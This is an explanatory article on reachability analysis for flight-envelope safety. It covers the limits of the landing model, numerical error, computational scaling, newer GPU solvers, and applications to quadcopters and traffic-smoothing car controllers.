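- It is recoverably safe if the aircraft stays within its limits when the pilot gives the best possible commands.

Each set contains the one before it, so the outer sets act as a warning zone. An aircraft that drifts out of the safe set can still recover for a while before it becomes unsafe.

Matni and Oishi then followed the Nagoya sequence through their model. While the crew and the autopilot were pushing in opposite directions, the aircraft was in the safe set for that mode. When the crew switched back to manual control, with the stabilizer still set for a 10° climb, the safe set was empty. The aircraft was only marginally safe, and would have stayed so if the crew had left the elevators alone. The command to climb took the aircraft through the recoverably safe set and into a stall. According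 to Matni and Oishi, the crew knew that the stabilizer was out of position but not how much this restricted what they could safely do.

The model reproduces the accident only in outline. It combines the mode logic of the A300 with aerodynamic data from an older jet, the DC-8, and Matni and Oishi chose the size of the pilot's commands. The quarter-range limit is also a judgment about normal flying, and a higher limit would shrink the safe set. Their follow-up paper, *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control*, extended the approach to other systems in which a person and an automatic controller act at the same time, and classified the person's input as assisting the automation, neutral or opposing it.

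## What the guarantee covers and how far it scales

Bayen and colleagues claim to prove that an aircraft whose state lies in the controllable set W can stay inside its flight envelope and reach the ground at an acceptable sink rate. They call the proof "valid only within the limits of this model". A real aircraft in the computed W could still fail to land safely if the model omits something important, if the computer put the edge of W in the wrong place, or if the equation only requires the aircraft to stay within its limits, not to touch down.

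### What the landing model leaves out

The landing equations leave out wind, so they use V for both airspeed, which determines lift, and ground speed, although the two differ in wind. If an aircraft with an airspeed of 79 m/s suddenly loses 5 m/s of headwind, its airspeed drops to 74 m/s before the autopilot can react, which is below the 75 m/s minimum for full flaps. Staying inside W does not protect against this unless designers keep a margin from its boundary.

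The method itself can handle wind. If player II, the opponent in the general theorem, controls the wind, the safe set contains only the states from which the autopilot succeeds against the worst wind within known bounds. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this approach can be too pessimistic, because it lets an uncertain quantity change abruptly at any instant. For instance, if designers were unsure of the aircraft's mass, the computation would allow for a mass that changed from moment to moment.

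Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, added wind to a model of the same aircraft, a DC9-30. The aircraft has lost engine power, and wind pushes it forward or back along its path with a force of up to 10,000 N. Its speed must stay between 61 and 83 m/s. It should also stay at least 5 m/s inside both limits, but it may enter these margins for a limited total time. If it may not enter them at all, it can land safely only from heights below about 22 m.

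That ceiling does not show the effect of wind alone, because the study also removes the engines and tightens the sink-rate limit to 0.91 m/s. The wind is also mild. A 10,000 N force changes the speed of a 60,000 kg aircraft by 0.17 m/s every second, so a 5 m/s loss of headwind would have to build up over 30 seconds to stay within the bound.

The control law also needs the exact state, so if a speed sensor reads 3 m/s too high, the aircraft could appear to be inside W when it is already outside. The model leaves out sideways motion, so it doesn't cover crosswinds or lining up with the runway. It lets the autopilot set the angle of attack directly or, in the four-variable version, its rate of change. Bayen and colleagues say that their computers could not handle a more realistic model.

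### Errors at the edge of the computed set

Even for the simplified model, the computer finds W only approximately. Mitchell and colleagues designed their program to be as accurate as possible, and they warn that its error "may be of either sign". If the computed unsafe set is slightly too small, the computed W is slightly too large and includes states from which the aircraft cannot avoid breaking a limit.

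Level set methods converge to the true solution as the grid gets finer, but this gives no error bound for a particular grid. In the pursuit game with a known answer, the largest error was about one grid cell. An engineer might therefore discard every state within a cell or two of the edge of W. This would be a sensible precaution but not a proof, because the landing problem has no known answer to check against.

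Some viability methods can ensure that their errors only make safe states count as unsafe, never the reverse. *Guaranteed Overapproximations of Unsafe Sets for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Bayen, Crück and Tomlin, 2002) takes this approach. At each step, such a scheme enlarges the set of states that the system might reach by a bound on the discretization error, so doubtful states count as unsafe. The resulting boundary is coarser and excludes some safe states. The 2007 landing sets come from level set methods and do not have this guarantee. Bayen and colleagues describe guaranteed approximations for larger models as work in progress.

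### Staying inside the envelope and touching down

The basic equation for a single mode identifies the states from which the aircraft cannot avoid breaking a limit. It does not require the aircraft to reach the ground. Since the limits permit a flight-path angle of 0°, an aircraft that could hold its speed in level flight would count as safe even if it never landed. At 80 m/s with full flaps, holding that speed would take about 52,500 N of thrust, a third of the maximum.

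In the DC9-30 landing runs, however, the engines are at idle and supply only 32,000 N. An energy calculation shows that the aircraft must then come down. Dividing its total energy by its weight gives a height, z + V²/(2g), which changes at the rate

d/dt [z + V²/(2g)] = V (T cos α − D) / (mg)

With full flaps, drag is at least 42,000 N at every permitted speed and angle of attack. It exceeds the thrust by at least 10,000 N, so the energy height falls by at least 1.3 m every second. The speed term can only vary between 287 m, at 75 m/s, and 351 m, at 83 m/s. An aircraft at 50 m that stays within its speed limits must therefore be on the ground within

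(50 + 351 − 287) / 1.3 ≈ 88 seconds.

In this mode, touchdown in finite time follows from the drag of the DC9-30, not from the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. An analysis with adjustable thrust would have to make touchdown an explicit target, as Mballo and colleagues do by requiring the aircraft to reach the landing zone within 10 seconds.

### Evidence from air traffic and flight tests

The practical tests the group cites concern aircraft separation. Mitchell and colleagues applied the pursuit game to recorded traffic from the Oakland control center, which covers northern California and Nevada. Controllers there must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart. For each pair of aircraft, the researchers treated one as the pursuer and the other as the evader, then swapped the roles. They counted a conflict whenever one aircraft was inside the unsafe set around the other.

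In about 1,600 cases, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. One conflict was between a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco and a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles. Judging from the recorded tracks, a controller resolved it by sending the first aircraft down to 24,000 ft.

This is good evidence that a three-variable model can be useful for real traffic. The evidence would be stronger if the paper also reported how many cases contained a conflict. It is not evidence about the landing sets, because the pursuit model does not include lift, drag or flaps.

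Bayen and colleagues also cite flight tests as evidence that an airliner could realistically use the landing method. After demonstrations with unmanned aircraft, engineers implemented the technique on a T-33 jet trainer and an F-15 fighter and carried out a successful avoidance maneuver. The flights support the idea that the technique can run on a crewed aircraft, but they did not test the accuracy of the DC9-30 sets.

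Regulators have approved autolanders on statistical evidence. Under Advisory Circular 120-28D, the US Federal Aviation Administration's 1999 guidance on landing in very low visibility, manufacturers had to show that touchdowns outside set limits would be extremely rare. They simulated many landings in varied wind and turbulence and checked the simulations against flight tests. These tests can include the wind, sensor errors and control software that the DC9-30 model omits, but they only sample the possible conditions. Reachability analysis covers every state of a much simpler aircraft model. Engineers could combine the two methods, for example by concentrating their simulations near the edge of W.

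### The cost of each extra variable

Adding the missing physics requires more variables, and the memory and computation needed grow exponentially with their number. With 100 points per axis, a grid holds 10⁶ values of J for three variables, 10⁸ for four and 10¹² for six. At four bytes per value, the six-variable grid needs 4 terabytes for a single copy of J. Describing the full motion of a rigid aircraft takes twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate.

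Finer grids also take more computation, because halving the spacing in three dimensions multiplies the number of points by eight and usually requires shorter time steps.

In the late 1990s, these methods could handle only two variables. By 2003, a problem with three variables took minutes, one with four took days and one with five took weeks. Bayen and colleagues wrote in 2007 that computations had become fast with up to four variables and were sometimes possible with five.

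### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

Since then, the full-grid method has become much faster without moving far beyond four variables. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, describe a solver for graphics processors (GPUs) that uses the same kind of numerical scheme as Mitchell's program. They ran it on a workstation card, the Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada, and on the Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer for robots. The table gives the time for one complete solution:

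| Problem | Variables | Points per axis | Total points | Workstation | Robot computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle drifting in constant wind | 2 | 200 | 40,000 | 6.8 ms | 18.6 ms |
| Pursuit game | 3 | 51 | 133,000 | 8.9 ms | 28.9 ms |
| Pursuit game | 3 | 101 | 1.03 million | 102 ms | 355 ms |
| Larger pursuit game | 4 | 31 | 0.92 million | 16.4 ms | 53.9 ms |
| Larger pursuit game | 4 | 51 | 6.8 million | 222 ms | not given |

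The landing model is not among the test problems, but it has as many variables as the first pursuit game. At such computing speeds, an aircraft could recompute its safe set in flight for its actual weight or a new wind estimate, instead of relying on one computed before takeoff.

The solver does not remove the exponential growth. Weekly and Bayen write that they "only move the constants". Two more variables at 51 points per axis would multiply the largest grid in the table by 2,601. One copy of J would then take about 70 gigabytes, and the workstation card has 20.

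Numerical choices also affected the size of the unsafe set in the four-variable tests. With default settings, the new solver's unsafe set was 7.1 to 7.5% smaller than that of hj_reachability, a widely used library from Stanford. Most of the gap came from differences in how the programs extend J beyond the edge of the grid and how much artificial smoothing they add. When the researchers matched these settings, the two sets agreed to within 0.6%.

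The lower-precision arithmetic that makes the solver fast adds further error. It changed up to 0.1% of the cells in the four-variable sets, and Weekly and Bayen recommend treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain.

When a model is too large for a single grid, the computer can analyze its parts separately if they do not affect one another. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, splitting a ten-variable model of a quadcopter near hover into two parts with four variables each and one with two. With 50 points per axis, a grid for the whole model would have about 10¹⁷ points, while the grid for each four-variable part has around 6 million.

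The split made the computation feasible, and it took two to three hours on a 2015 laptop. Starting from a coarse grid cut the time to about five minutes, and an update that started from the previous solution took about two minutes. The landing equations do not split this way, because speed and flight-path angle each affect how the other changes.

Some newer methods compute J at one state at a time, without a grid. According to Weekly and Bayen, recent versions replace the nonlinear equations with linear ones, bound the resulting error and treat it as an extra worst-case disturbance. The result is conservative but guaranteed. The method can handle many more variables, but it does not map the whole boundary.

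Neural networks can also approximate J for large models. Weekly and Bayen describe them as fast to use but harder to certify than a grid solution. Training typically reduces the error at sampled states, but a small average error does not rule out a large one at the aircraft's actual state. Mballo and colleagues make the related point that using penalties during training to teach a network safety limits gives no guarantee in use.

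### Verifying other automated controllers

Researchers have applied the same analysis to other aircraft. Mballo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of flight-envelope protection for a NASA tiltwing design, which tilts its wing to switch between hovering and forward flight.

Another use is to place a safety filter around a controller that learns from experience. In the framework that Herbert and colleagues build on, the quadcopter also measures the wind as it flies. If the wind differs from what the designers assumed, a statistical model estimates new bounds and the computer updates the safe set. Meanwhile, the quadcopter stays in a smaller region where the old assumptions still hold. Because the new bounds are estimates, the guarantee holds only with high probability. The group tested the framework in simulation.

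Weekly and Bayen argue that this kind of protection is essential for self-driving cars and robots that rely on large learned models, because nobody can certify the worst-case behavior of such models by inspection. Their main demonstration is a simulation in which six quadcopters divide up wildfires according to which can reach each one first in changing wind. They have not yet tested their solver as a safety filter, and they leave a test in conditions that change during a mission to future work.

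Bayen also helped apply reachability analysis to the FollowerStopper, a car controller designed to smooth out stop-and-go traffic by adjusting a car's speed to the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front. Engineers had tested it on the road only up to 8 m/s. Chou, Gibson and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper*, checked whether it would be safe at highway speeds. Their model tracks the gap, the difference in speed and the speed of the following car. The car in front is player II and may brake or accelerate in the worst possible way, within bounds taken from real driving.

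They first defined "unsafe" as a collision. By that standard, the controller could safely handle every situation in more than 1,100 miles of recorded human driving. But in simulations based on the same recordings, it followed the car in front much more closely at high speed than the human driver had.

Chou and colleagues then changed the definition of an unsafe state to one in which the gap is shorter than the distance the car travels in 0.4 seconds, the smallest time gap in the recordings. At 30 m/s, this is 12 m. The original controller failed the new test. They modified it so that the gaps at which it slows down grow with speed, and it passed. The new safe set still covered all the recorded driving, but the group had not yet tested the modified controller on a real car.
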